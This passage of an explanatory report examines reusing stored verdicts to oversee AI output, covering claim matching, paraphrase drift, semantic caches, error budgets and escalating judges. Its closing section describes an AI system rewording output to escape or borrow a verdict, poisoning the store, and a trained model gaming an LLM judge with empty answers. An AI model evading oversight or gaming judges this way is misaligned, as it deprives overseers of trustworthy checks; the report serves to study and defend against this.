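Shaar and colleagues then trained a model to rank the sentences of each transcript, putting first those that a stored verdict could settle. The best single text-similarity measure reached a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.303. Combining 19 measures raised this to 0.491, and ignoring the half-true claims brought the best score to 0.522. Three of the 19 measures came from a model that estimates whether one sentence entails, contradicts or has no bearing on another. They were nearly useless alone, with a MAP of 0.051 at best, but removing them from the best combination lowered its score to 0.475, a larger drop than from removing any other type of measure.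 Entailment seems to help once other measures show that two claims are about the same thing.

Language models have improved a lot since 2021, so a current system would probably rank the sentences better. A more lasting difficulty is that people often disagree about whether a verdict transfers. The annotators' agreement on this was only 0.42 out of a possible 1, and was no better for stance.

### Does the search still find the claim?

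The most detailed test of how rewording affects the search comes from Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*. They edited claims in six ways that fact-checkers see on social media:

- **Casing:** for example, writing the whole claim in capitals.
- **Typos:** spelling mistakes, abbreviations and slang.
- **Negation:** adding one "not", or two.
- **Entity replacement:** changing one or all of the names, as when "a Harvard study" becomes "an Oxford study".
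- **Model rewrites:** asking a language model to put the claim in other words.
- **Dialect:** rewriting the claim in African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or Jamaican Patois.

GPT-4o made all the edits except the changes of case. Given the claim and its fact-check, it wrote five candidates for each type of edit. A second call to GPT-4o then rejected candidates if the fact-check no longer applied, if the main claim had changed, or if the text did not sound like a social media user. Most types of edit had a light and a heavy version.

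Magomere and colleagues report that three of them checked 60 of the edited claims by hand. They found that every edit the model had accepted was valid, but that the model had accepted only 56 percent of the valid edits. The accepted edits may therefore be easier to match than those in real use. The sample covered typos, names and dialects but not negation, where validity is hardest to judge.

The researchers tested BM25 keyword search and eleven embedding models, two of which were fine-tuned versions of others. In one test, they searched 14,231 short verified claims for matches to 202 tweets. In the other, they searched 59,951 full fact-checking articles for matches to 537 claims. They scored each method by MAP on the first 20 results (MAP@20). They then used a reranker to reorder the top 50 results and measured the loss again.

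The table shows the change in MAP@20, in percentage points, for two of the twelve models on the short claims. Sentence-T5 Large is mid-sized. NV-Embed-v2, which was the most robust of the twelve, is built on a language model with seven billion parameters.

| Edit | Sentence-T5 Large, search only | Sentence-T5 Large, with reranker | NV-Embed-v2, search only | NV-Embed-v2, with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
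| All capitals | −9.9 | −4.8 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Heavy typos | −5.4 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| One negation | −27.2 | −18.5 | −0.5 | −7.6 |
| Two negations | −14.7 | −12.4 | −2.4 | −6.3 |
| All names replaced | −5.4 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Heavy model rewrite | +1.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Jamaican Patois | −3.4 | −1.9 | −0.2 | −2.2 |

One model that treats capital and small letters as different symbols lost 35.4 points when the claim was in capitals, the largest loss in the test. A reranker recovered only about ten of those points, but converting everything to lower case would avoid the problem. Typos did the most damage to keyword search, which lost 15 points because a misspelled word no longer matches anything.

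The edits most relevant to AI oversight are the rewrites by a language model, since an AI system's output is usually fluent and correctly spelled. On the short claims, no search method lost more than 1.7 points on these rewrites, and several did better than on the original tweets, probably because the rewrite was cleaner. On the full articles, one widely used model lost 9.2 points on heavy rewrites, though the reranker recovered almost all of it. A system that rewords its output to avoid a match may be much harder to catch than one that paraphrases without that aim.

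The strongest model, NV-Embed-v2, also lost 13 points on the full articles when GPT-4o replaced every name in a claim, and nearly 12 with the reranker. Part of this drop may be correct, because changing the names can change the claim. For example, a verdict on what a Harvard study found does not settle what an Oxford study found.

### When a negated claim counts as a match

Magomere and colleagues count a negated claim as a correct match for the original fact-check. As with the claims about a blue and a red sky, this works for a fact-checker who reads the article but not for a program that copies the verdict. The program would mark "Vitamin D does not halve the risk of flu" as false, based on an article that shows it is true.

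Sentence-T5 Large did badly by this measure because its scores for the right article dropped when someone added "not" to the claim. The researchers suggest this is due to its training on sentence pairs, which used contradictory sentences as wrong answers, so the model learned to separate a claim from its negation. This sensitivity would be an advantage for automatic reuse, as in a semantic cache. NV-Embed-v2, the best model for search, hardly reacted to the negation and would be more likely to return the wrong verdict. The reranker may also have reacted to the changed meaning, which would explain why NV-Embed-v2 lost more points with the reranker than without it.

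A program has to work out what each sentence means and then apply the rules of entailment, because reversing the verdict whenever it sees "not" does not always work. In the study's example, the claim "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" is false because Covid-19 is deadlier. The negated version, "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu", ordinarily means that Covid-19 is less deadly than flu, which is also false. The program should therefore copy the verdict here, but reverse it for the vitamin D claim.

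### Making the search more robust

One remedy is to simplify the new claim before searching. Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov (2023), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, called this *claim normalization* and defined it as reducing a long, noisy post to its central assertion in a checkable form. They collected 6,388 social media posts and the short claims fact-checkers had written for them. The posts average 45 words and the claims 16. Magomere and colleagues used GPT-4o to normalize each edited claim before the search.

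They also tried two ways of retraining a small embedding model called MPNet. Fine-tuning used contrastive training on 1,195 correct pairs of claims and fact-checks, with hard negatives. The alternative, *knowledge distillation*, needs no fact-checks. It starts with two copies of the model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that changes. For an original claim c and an edited version c′, training minimises

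loss = |T(c) − S(c)|² + |T(c) − S(c′)|²

where T and S are the embeddings from the teacher and the student. The first term keeps the student's embedding of the original claim where it was, and the second pulls the edited version towards the same place. GPT-4o supplied 11,593 pairs of original and edited claims, and pairing different edits of the same claim brought the total to 70,954.

These are the MAP@20 scores on edited claims, searching the short verified claims without a reranker:

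| Method | Typos | Negation | Names replaced | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| With distillation | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| With fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With normalization | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| With fine-tuning and normalization | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| NV-Embed-v2, unchanged | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Each method helped, and fine-tuning and normalization worked well together. Choosing a stronger model helped more than all of them, but it made searches slower and required more storage.

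Two of these methods carry a risk for automatic reuse that the scores do not measure. The pairs used for distillation included negated claims, so training pulls a claim and its negation closer together. This improves search but makes similarity even less reliable for judging whether the old verdict applies.

Normalization can change the strength of a claim. One post in Sundriyal and colleagues' dataset said that higher levels of aluminium in the body "have been linked to" osteoporosis and Alzheimer's disease, and that cooking with foil can contaminate food. The fact-checkers reworded this as a claim that cooking in aluminium foil causes Alzheimer's. A model that learns from such examples may turn a cautious statement into a bold one, then match it to a verdict of false that the original does not deserve. The method Sundriyal and colleagues propose may add to this tendency because it tells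 the model to prioritize claims that are likely to be false or harmful.

A summary that replaces "is linked to" with "causes" and leaves the rest alone would still score well under the usual scoring. According to *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a claim normalization competition that year used METEOR, which compares two texts by their matching words, word stems and synonyms. An overseer can reduce the risk of reusing a verdict that no longer applies by searching with the normalized claim but comparing the stored verdict with the original wording.

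All the systems did much worse on new material. Magomere and colleagues tested them on 721 claims from Meedan, the non-profit behind the WhatsApp tipline software, with 1,261 fact-checks to search. NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.64 on these claims, down from about 0.97 on the original tweets, even though it had less than a tenth as many fact-checks to search. Normalization raised its score only to 0.65. MPNet's score rose from 0.53 to 0.62 with fine-tuning and normalization.

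These claims had no artificial edits, so the fall must have other causes. They came from another platform and period, covered other topics, and averaged 150 words instead of 42. For the strongest model, moving to a new kind of text caused a far larger fall than any single edit did. An overseer who builds a store for one type of AI output should therefore test it again before using it on another.

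Normalizing claims with a language model can also cause missed matches. GPT-4o refused to process two claims because they contained sensitive political or religious statements, which fact-checkers often deal with.

### Drift over many retellings

So far, each new claim was one step away from the stored one. AI systems also summarise and rewrite texts that other AI systems have written, and paraphrase drift can then set in. Suppose that a judge has approved the first of these sentences, and that each of the others is a rewrite of the one before:

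1. In one trial, older adults who took vitamin D daily caught flu slightly less often.
2. In one trial, older adults who took vitamin D daily caught flu less often.
3. Older adults who take vitamin D daily catch flu less often.
4. Taking vitamin D daily protects older adults against flu.
5. Vitamin D protects against flu.

Each sentence is similar to the ones next to it, but the original verdict covers only the second. The third presents the result of one trial as a general fact, the fourth presents a difference between groups as an effect, and the fifth omits the age group and the daily dose.

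Near-identity is not transitive. If A is nearly the same as B, and B is nearly the same as C, A and C may still differ noticeably. For example, two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart. After three steps of this size in the same direction, the first and last texts are about 55 degrees apart, and their similarity is 0.58. If each step goes in an unrelated direction, the expected similarity is 0.86 after three steps (0.95³) and 0.60 after ten (0.95¹⁰).

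Entailment, by contrast, is transitive. If each version of a claim follows from the one before, the last follows from the first, so a verdict of "true" still applies. For a verdict of "false" to still apply, each version must entail the one before. A check that only measures similarity doesn't guarantee entailment in either direction.

The risk of misapplying a verdict is greatest if the system stores every matched rewording with the old verdict attached. The next search can then match a rewording instead of the claim that the judge checked, so the verdict can pass from one rewording to the next. If the system compares each new text only with the wording that the judge saw, successive rewordings will eventually stop matching, but then the claim only needs another check.

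Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, the original text described a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. The number stayed the same while its meaning changed twice, so a keyword search might still have found the original story.

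In the most demanding set-up, where each round passed the text through four other languages, only about 5 percent of the facts still agreed with the originals after ten rounds. Simple rephrasing in English also made the texts less accurate, more steadily and with no clear sign of levelling off by round 100. But the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and making their output less random helped a great deal. When Mohamed and colleagues almost eliminated randomness in translations through French, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same.

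Larger models may not drift far from the original sentence when they paraphrase repeatedly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o, to paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The models soon began to alternate between two similar versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two steps earlier. In one example, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate kept switching between "in this way" and "in this manner", and between "safeguard" and "protection". The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between models or raised the randomness. However, the researchers always continued with the most probable of ten paraphrases, which favours stock phrases.

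A text that stops changing as it is reworded may still have lost its original meaning. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) warn in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that biases too small to notice in a single output can build up along a chain of outputs and pull texts towards a common end state.

One such bias is toward making claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as less certain. Most of the change in scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but the change in radiology reports kept growing with each round. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Larger models were not consistently better,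 and Claude Opus 4.7 made 17 percent of the radiology sentences more certain in a single paraphrase.

Models tend to drop words like "may" when they rewrite text, which makes claims stronger. If the judge found the cautious version false, the stronger one is false too, but approval of the cautious version doesn't carry over. Models that rewrite approved text will therefore tend to produce claims that nobody has approved, in wording that looks almost the same.

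When asked to preserve the certainty of the scientific sentences, the models raised it about as often as they lowered it, but they still changed it in about 40 percent of the rewrites. These figures depend on another language model's judgment of which text sounded more certain. Belem and colleagues' human annotators agreed with each other only weakly, so many of the changes were probably slight.

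An overseer cannot estimate long-term drift from a short test. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and then merging it again. After two edits, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had preserved almost the same share of the documents, 91.5 and 91.1 percent. After 20 edits, they had preserved 48.3 and 64.1 percent. Even the three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. The tasks were much harder than paraphrasing a sentence, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to drift in a verdict store, but the way small errors accumulated is relevant to any long chain of edits.

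A false claim can also keep appearing in texts that no longer endorse it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated small communities in which language models wrote articles over five rounds. In some communities, the models read the previous round's articles along with outside sources, while in others they read more outside material in place of those articles. The outside sources contained three false accounts for every true one. By the last round, articles by models that had read earlier articles were 7.3 percentage points more likely than the others to contain the complete false claim, but 8.3 points less likely to endorse it. The results varied between models and between the twelve facts Liu tested.

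Many of these articles presented the false claim as something others had said, or as one side of an unresolved dispute. A stored verdict of false applies to the claim but not to a sentence that accurately reports that people make it. An overseer that flags every mention will also flag accurate reports and even corrections. If it flags only endorsements, the claim stays in circulation, and the next model to use one of these articles may state it as fact.

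## How sure must the match be before a verdict is reused without a new judgment?

Comparing the wording of two claims rarely proves that an old verdict settles the new claim, so an overseer has to decide how much doubt to accept. The right balance between repeating checks and accepting false matches depends on the resources a new judgment takes and the harm a wrong verdict does.

### The price of a reused verdict

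Let *r* be the share of outputs that receive a reused verdict, *L* the cost of a lookup and *J* the cost of a fresh judgment. The system looks up every output but pays for a judgment only when it doesn't reuse a verdict, so the expected cost per output is

cost = L + (1 − r) × J

*MemBoost* (Köster, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this formula for a system in which a small language model reuses stored answers where it can and passes other questions to a larger model. Reuse saves money when r × J is greater than L. If a lookup costs 1 cent and a judgment costs $5, the overseer saves money by reusing more than one verdict per 500 outputs.

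Since saving money is this easy, errors are the real limit on reuse. If e_R is the share of reused verdicts that are wrong and e_J is the share of fresh ones, then

overall error = r × e_R + (1 − r) × e_J

Suppose that 4 percent of matches are false, 2 percent of the stored verdicts are stale and 5 percent were wrong from the start. If these faults are independent, the share of reused verdicts with at least one of them is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.95), so about 10.6 percent are unsound. Perfect matching would reduce this to 6.9 percent. If the faults are not independent, the unsound share could be anywhere from 5 percent, if they overlap as much as possible, to 11 percent, if they never overlap. Somewhat fewer verdicts will be wrong than unsound, because an unsound verdict can be right by luck, as when a false claim is matched to a different false claim.

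Reusing a verdict is worthwhile if the cost of a fresh judgment is greater than the expected harm from the extra errors. If *H* is the harm done by one wrong verdict, the condition is

J > (e_R − e_J) × H

If we assume that every unsound verdict is wrong and that fresh judgments are wrong 5 percent of the time, a $5 judgment is worth skipping only if a wrong verdict does less than about $89 of harm. With perfect matching, the limit rises to about $263. Wrongly approving a dangerous output may do far more harm than wrongly rejecting a harmless one, in which case approvals need a stricter cut-off than rejections.

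### One cut-off for everything

Semantic caches are the closest systems to verdict reuse that have good measurements, but they reuse answers rather than verdicts. A paragraph on vitamin D and flu could answer both "Does vitamin D halve the risk of flu?" and "Is it untrue that vitamin D halves the risk of flu?", but the claims behind these two questions need opposite verdicts. Most caches also store the model's answers without checking them.

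The simplest caches reuse an answer whenever the similarity between a new query and an earlier one exceeds a fixed threshold. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, last revised November 2026) tests this method on two public datasets. LmArena has 60,000 chatbot prompts, many of them paraphrases written by a model, and SearchQueries has 150,000 short queries from a web search log. A reused answer counts as correct if the dataset puts the new and earlier queries in the same group. The table gives percentages of all requests.

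| Similarity cut-off | LmArena: reused | LmArena: wrong | SearchQueries: reused | SearchQueries: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7 | 11.4 | 85.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.97 | 72.8 | 5.2 | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 1.4 |

The same threshold produces different rates of reuse on different material. At 0.97, the cache reuses an answer for most of the chatbot prompts but for little more than a quarter of the searches.

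Suppose an overseer has 10,000 outputs that match a verdict store the way the search queries matched the cache. As assumed above, each judgment costs $5 and is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the other figures are also unchanged.

| | No reuse | Strict cut-off (0.99) | Loose cut-off (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused verdicts | 0 | 1,090 | 8,560 |
| Fresh judgments | 10,000 | 8,910 | 1,440 |
| Total cost | $50,000 | $44,650 | $7,300 |
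| False matches | 0 | 137 | 3,430 |
| Correct matches to a stale or wrong verdict | 0 | 66 | 354 |
| Errors in fresh judgments | 500 | 445 | 72 |
| All unsound verdicts | 500 | 648 | 3,856 |

The strict cut-off saves $5,350 but adds 148 unsound verdicts, a saving of about $36 per unsound verdict. Moving to the loose cut-off saves another $37,350 but adds 3,208 more unsound verdicts, a saving of about $12 for each. The overseer should therefore judge everything afresh if an unsound verdict does more than $36 of harm, use the strict cut-off if the harm is between $12 and $36, and use the loose one if it is less than $12.

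The count of false matches is inflated, however, because the dataset often puts queries with the same meaning in different groups. For example, it treats "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card" as different questions. From one human annotator's check, Xin and Abouelseoud estimate that 88 percent of the supposed errors above 0.97 on SearchQueries are not errors. That would leave about 16 false matches at the strict cut-off, which would then be worth using for harms of up to about $150. Most of the errors at the loose cut-off are real. The annotator's verdicts on 50 less similar pairs suggest roughly 2,200 false matches there, though the sample is too small for a precise figure.

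### A cut-off for each entry

A single cut-off treats all stored entries alike, although some have close neighbours with different meanings and others do not. vCache, a system from 2025, learns a separate rule for each entry. The operator sets an error budget δ, for example 1 percent of queries, and the system then works as follows:

1. When it sends a query to the language model, it finds the most similar stored entry. It records the similarity and whether the stored answer would have been correct.
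2. Once an entry has four such records, the system fits a curve for the probability that the stored answer is correct at similarity *s*: P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(s − t))). Here *t* is the similarity at which the answer is correct half the time, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises.
3. Four records are very few, so the system takes a pessimistic reading of the curve. Call the resulting probability of a wrong answer *w*.
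4. It reuses the answer with probability δ/w, or always if w is no greater than δ.

With a budget of 1 percent and a w of 4 percent, the system reuses the answer a quarter of the time. The probability that it reuses a wrong answer is then 0.25 × 0.04, or 1 percent. The guarantee holds only if the curve has the right shape and queries are drawn independently from a source that doesn't change.

vCache is safe but reuses fewer answers than it could. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that it made only 12 to 55 percent of the errors its budget allowed. On their three main datasets, 33 to 64 percent of queries were matched to an entry with fewer than four records, and vCache never reuses answers from such entries. With an error budget of 1 percent, it reused answers for 16.4 percent of LmArena prompts and 3.5 percent of searches.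 Xin and Abouelseoud got only 1.2 and 0.8 percent with their own version. They attribute these low figures to paraphrases of one question being spread over several entries, which left few entries with enough records. The two teams also ordered the queries differently, which may account for some of the gap.

A verdict store would have the same difficulty, but worse, because each record requires a careful judgment and most claims will not come up four more times. The moderation system CaseLaw avoids this by setting each case's threshold from the case itself, but its method gives no guarantee about errors.

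The budget also limits only the errors that the system can detect. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a test of a cache modelled on vCache. The cache counted a stored answer as correct if it agreed with the model's fresh answer. The model was right only 8 to 38 percent of the time, and 62 to 92 percent of the reused answers were wrong. The cache could still keep to its budget because the fresh answers were wrong too. Likewise, a budget based on agreement with a fresh judge doesn't count mistakes that the judge would repeat.

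The same work tested a cache that stores only verified answers and reuses them for exact repeats. The cache could answer just 13 percent of queries in one step. A version that also matches reworded queries would be the closest equivalent to a verdict store, but it has not been tested.

### A running account of errors

Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, applies the budget to the whole stream of queries instead of to each query. It groups confirmed paraphrases so they share records, and gives each new query a risk score. It then reuses answers for the safest queries first and continues to riskier ones as long as its estimated total error stays within the budget.

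To keep that estimate honest, the system audits itself. With a small probability φ, it sends a query that it was about to answer from the store to the language model instead, and checks whether the stored answer would have been wrong. If *A* audits have found an error, the estimated number of wrong answers that users have received is

A × (1 − φ)/φ

Suppose the system audits 5 percent of these queries and finds 6 errors. It has probably served about 6 × 0.95/0.05 = 114 wrong answers. If it has handled 10,000 queries with an error budget of 1 percent, it was allowed 100 wrong answers, so it tightens the cut-off. The estimate is right on average, whatever order the queries arrive in, because the system picks the audits at random. But with so few errors found, the estimate could easily be off by 50.

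Surplus kept to its budget in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget that Cui and colleagues tested, and vCache in 14. On the three shuffled datasets, Surplus also reused 40 percent more answers than vCache, though the gain looks smaller in absolute terms. With a budget of 1 percent, Surplus reused answers for 25.5 percent of LmArena prompts but only 6.9 percent of searches. About 30 percent of the searches had no paraphrase in the data, so no method could have reused an answer for them.

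Random audits would suit a verdict store because they test both the match and the stored verdict. But they take a lot of work when each one needs a careful judge. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of reused verdicts are wrong, an overseer would have to check about 300 of them at random and find no errors.

### What a guarantee assumes

*Conformal* methods use a labelled sample to set a cut-off with a guarantee about future errors. For each case in the sample, the overseer works out whether a given cut-off would have led to a wrong reuse. If there are *n* cases and *k* wrong reuses, the overseer chooses the loosest cut-off for which

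(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ

With 999 cases and a budget of 1 percent, the cut-off must cause no more than 9 wrong reuses in the sample. The probability of a wrong reuse on the next case is then at most 1 percent, averaged over the samples the overseer might have drawn.

The proof requires the labelled cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It holds even if the embeddings are poor. Cui and colleagues set a conformal cut-off on the first 10 percent of each stream and kept it fixed. Errors stayed within the budget when the queries arrived in random order. When the queries were sorted by topic, errors reached 11 to 13 times a budget of 1 percent, and as much as 18 times the budget in the worst run overall.

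The assumption fails in oversight for several ordinary reasons. A developer releases a new model that writes differently, or users turn to a new subject. As the store grows, a new claim becomes more likely to have a close neighbour that doesn't settle it. If the overseer takes labels only from outputs that went to a fresh judge, the sample leaves out the confident matches, whose verdicts the system reuses. An AI system that rewords its output in response to earlier rejections breaks the assumption deliberately.

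Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average. A store's overall error rate could stay within 1 percent even if most of the errors were on medical claims. An overseer who cares about one subject has to calibrate on that subject separately, which takes many more labels.

### Checking doubtful matches before reuse

Another approach is to spend a little more on the doubtful matches. Xin and Abouelseoud tested a scheme with two cut-offs. The system reuses an answer directly if the similarity is at least 0.97 and rejects the match below a lower limit, such as 0.80. Between the two, a second model reads the new query and the stored answer, and decides whether they fit. If a share *g* of outputs goes to this verifier at a cost of *V* each, the expected cost becomes

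cost = L + g × V + (1 − r) × J

The researchers compared the scheme with a single cut-off that makes the same share of errors, and asked how many more answers it could reuse. They also added a third dataset of 60,000 questions from the website Quora. This is the gain in percentage points of all requests:

| Dataset | Perfect verifier, best result | Off-the-shelf verifier | Verifier trained on the same dataset, best result |
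|---|---|---|---|
| LmArena | +20.6 | +0.9 to +3.1 | +6.9 |
| SearchQueries | +27.9 | −1.7 to 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Quora | +11.3 | −0.5 to 0.0 | +0.9 |

The perfect verifier reads the dataset's labels, so its results are an upper limit. The off-the-shelf verifier, a small reranker trained on web searches, fell far short of that limit. On SearchQueries it was worse than having no verifier. Two larger rerankers were no better at telling good matches from bad ones. Training the small reranker on labelled matches from each dataset helped at all 18 settings tested, but it still missed most of the possible gain.

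Xin runs a company that sells this kind of verification, though the weak results for the off-the-shelf model do little to promote it. A more important limit is that the study tested only small rerankers, which run in about 33 milliseconds. Chatbot users need that speed, but an overseer whose alternative is a careful judgment that can take days could use a much stronger model. How well that would work is unclear. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 doubtful matches. In Xin and Abouelseoud's check of their own doubtful matches, a DeepSeek model agreed with the annotator only 71 percent of the time on whether an answer was reusable. The models, instructions and samples all differed, so an overseer would have to measure agreement on its own material.

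A helpful verifier can become harmful when traffic changes. Xin and Abouelseoud trained verifiers on customer messages that two companies received on Twitter between 2014 and 2017, and scored them by the probability of ranking a reusable match above a non-reusable one. Training raised the score from 0.67 to 0.72 for Amazon but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.68 for Comcast. The share of Comcast's doubtful matches that were reusable rose from 1.0 percent in the training period to 5.2 percent in the later test period. More training data from the early period generally made the verifier worse.

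A simple statistical test of the share of reusable matches detected the change at Comcast, about 60 percent of the way through the test period, and raised no false alarm for Amazon. The test needs a steady supply of fresh labels, and the researchers tried it only on these two companies. The low shares are also a reason for caution about the public datasets. In this customer traffic, at least 94 of every 100 doubtful matches were wrong, so even a verifier that rarely accepts a bad match could accept more bad matches than good ones.

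### Checking doubtful matches afterwards

Krites, a system from Singh and colleagues, checks uncertain matches without making the user wait. It keeps one store of carefully reviewed answers and another of ordinary ones. When a query is close to a reviewed answer but not close enough for automatic reuse, the user gets whatever the system would have returned without the check. A language model then decides in the background whether the reviewed answer would have fitted. If so, the system saves the new wording with that answer for next time.

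In simulations with a perfect verifier, this design raised the share of requests that received a reviewed answer from 8.2 to 19.4 percent on LmArena and from 2.2 to 8.6 percent on SearchQueries. An overseer could use it to learn new wordings of old claims, sending each doubtful case to a fresh judge the first time it appears. The design also limits paraphrase drift, because the verifier always compares a new wording with the original reviewed entry.

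Singh and colleagues put an upper limit of ε × p on the error added by an imperfect verifier, where ε is how often it wrongly approves a match and p is the share of traffic that uses approved matches. If ε is 1 percent and p is 10 percent, that is at most one extra error per 1,000 requests. But this limit is too low if ε is a share of all the pairs the verifier judges. Suppose it judges 1,000 pairs, approves all 100 good ones and wrongly approves 10 others. Its false approvals are 1 percent of all pairs but 9 percent of the approved ones, and users see only the approved ones. A mistake on a popular claim is also repeated every time the claim comes up.

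### Looking for the condition that changed

A verifier does better if it is given specific conditions to check. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeCache, which lists the conditions a stored answer depends on, such as who has given permission or what date the question concerns. It compares these with the new request and averages the mismatches into a risk score. It also blocks direct reuse whenever it finds an outright contradiction, because an average can hide one decisive conflict. If five conditions match perfectly and the sixth conflicts completely, the average mismatch is only 0.17. For a verdict on vitamin D, the conditions would include the dose, the population and the outcome.

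SafeCache then reuses the answer, sends it to a verifier or generates a new one. Its developers used a separate set of examples to choose the limits that reuse the most safe answers without exceeding a target for unsafe reuse or a quota of verifier calls. On 3,225 test pairs, with a quota of 30 percent, it safely reused answers for 40.2 percent of requests, and 0.37 percent of the reused answers were unsafe. A fixed cut-off of 0.70 gave slightly more safe reuse, 43.4 percent, but 21.2 percent of its reused answers were unsafe. Without the contradiction check, SafeCache's unsafe share rose to 0.94 percent and its safe reuse fell to 31.9 percent.

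In a version with a smaller quota, generating new answers for every doubtful case eliminated unsafe reuse but lowered safe reuse by 13 percentage points. The verifier is therefore useful mainly for identifying doubtful matches that are safe to reuse. The test pairs varied the same kinds of conditions that SafeCache's rules check, such as authorisation and time, so SafeCache may miss more conflicts of other kinds.

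### Escalating when a judge is unsure

An overseer can apply the same logic to judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgment. The main task was to choose the better of two answers.

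With a threshold of 0.9, the pair of judges was right on 93.4 percent of 1,610 test cases and cost 41 percent as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right on 92.5 percent. The saving depended on how difficult the material was, because the pair escalated 25 percent of ordinary comparisons but 65 percent of those that involved hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. On two new sets of difficult cases, the pair matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but escalated 74 percent and saved only a quarter of the cost.

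Li and colleagues also tested how to choose a threshold from about 100 labelled cases. Each case scores +1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the strong judge is right, and 0 otherwise. If *d* is the average score, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of cases, the overseer takes the lowest threshold for which

d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

This requires reasonable confidence that the combined system is no more than two percentage points worse. In one set of 100 cases, a threshold of 0.9 gave an average loss of exactly two points, which would have been acceptable on the average alone. But the formula gave −4.3 points, so the researchers moved to 0.95, which gave no loss. In their simulations, this caution cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45 percent to about 5 percent. However, if the two systems are right on exactly the same 100 cases, *s* is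 0 and the formula makes no allowance for chance. The threshold then passes, although the true rate of losses could still be as high as 3 percent.

A threshold chosen on one kind of material can fail on another. With a different strong judge, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 from 96 cases, only 32 of them difficult, and considered only the average. The combined system then lost 4.8 points on new difficult cases.

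Escalation also fails when the cheap judge is confidently wrong. Among JEV's verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence, 1.5 percent were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, compared with 7.9 percent when the worse answer was more elaborate. When JEV checked 200 general answers for false statements without reference text, it was right 53.5 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

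## Can an AI system reword its output to escape or borrow a verdict?

Paraphrase drift is a change in wording through habit or chance, which sometimes breaks a match. Rewording is deliberate when a person, an AI system or a training process selects a wording because of how the matcher responds to it. This selection favours wordings that the matcher gets wrong, so error rates from ordinary traffic are a poor guide to how often the matcher will fail on deliberately reworded outputs.

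There are three ways to exploit a verdict store. *Escape* means rewording a claim so that the search doesn't match it to its stored verdict. For example, if a judge has rejected "People who take vitamin D every day get influenza half as often", the assistant might say the same thing in words that the search doesn't connect to the rejection. *Borrowing* means making a different claim that the matcher treats as the same as an approved one. If a judge has approved "In one trial, older adults who took vitamin D daily caught flu slightly less often", the assistant might write a much stronger claim that still matches it. *Poisoning* means placing a bad entry in the store so that later outputs match it, which can give them wrong verdicts even if their authors did nothing unusual.

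### How training can teach evasion by accident

A model can escape or borrow a verdict without intending to. Suppose a developer rewards a model when its output matches an approved entry and penalises it when the output matches a rejected one. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so wordings that exploit the matcher's mistakes become more common, even if the model has no information about the store.

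*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to accidental borrowing of a verdict. The researchers trained a model to solve problems. The language model Qwen2.5-72B judged each answer by comparing it with a stored correct answer and replying yes or no. In one run, the trained model's answers shrank to short phrases that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept approving them.

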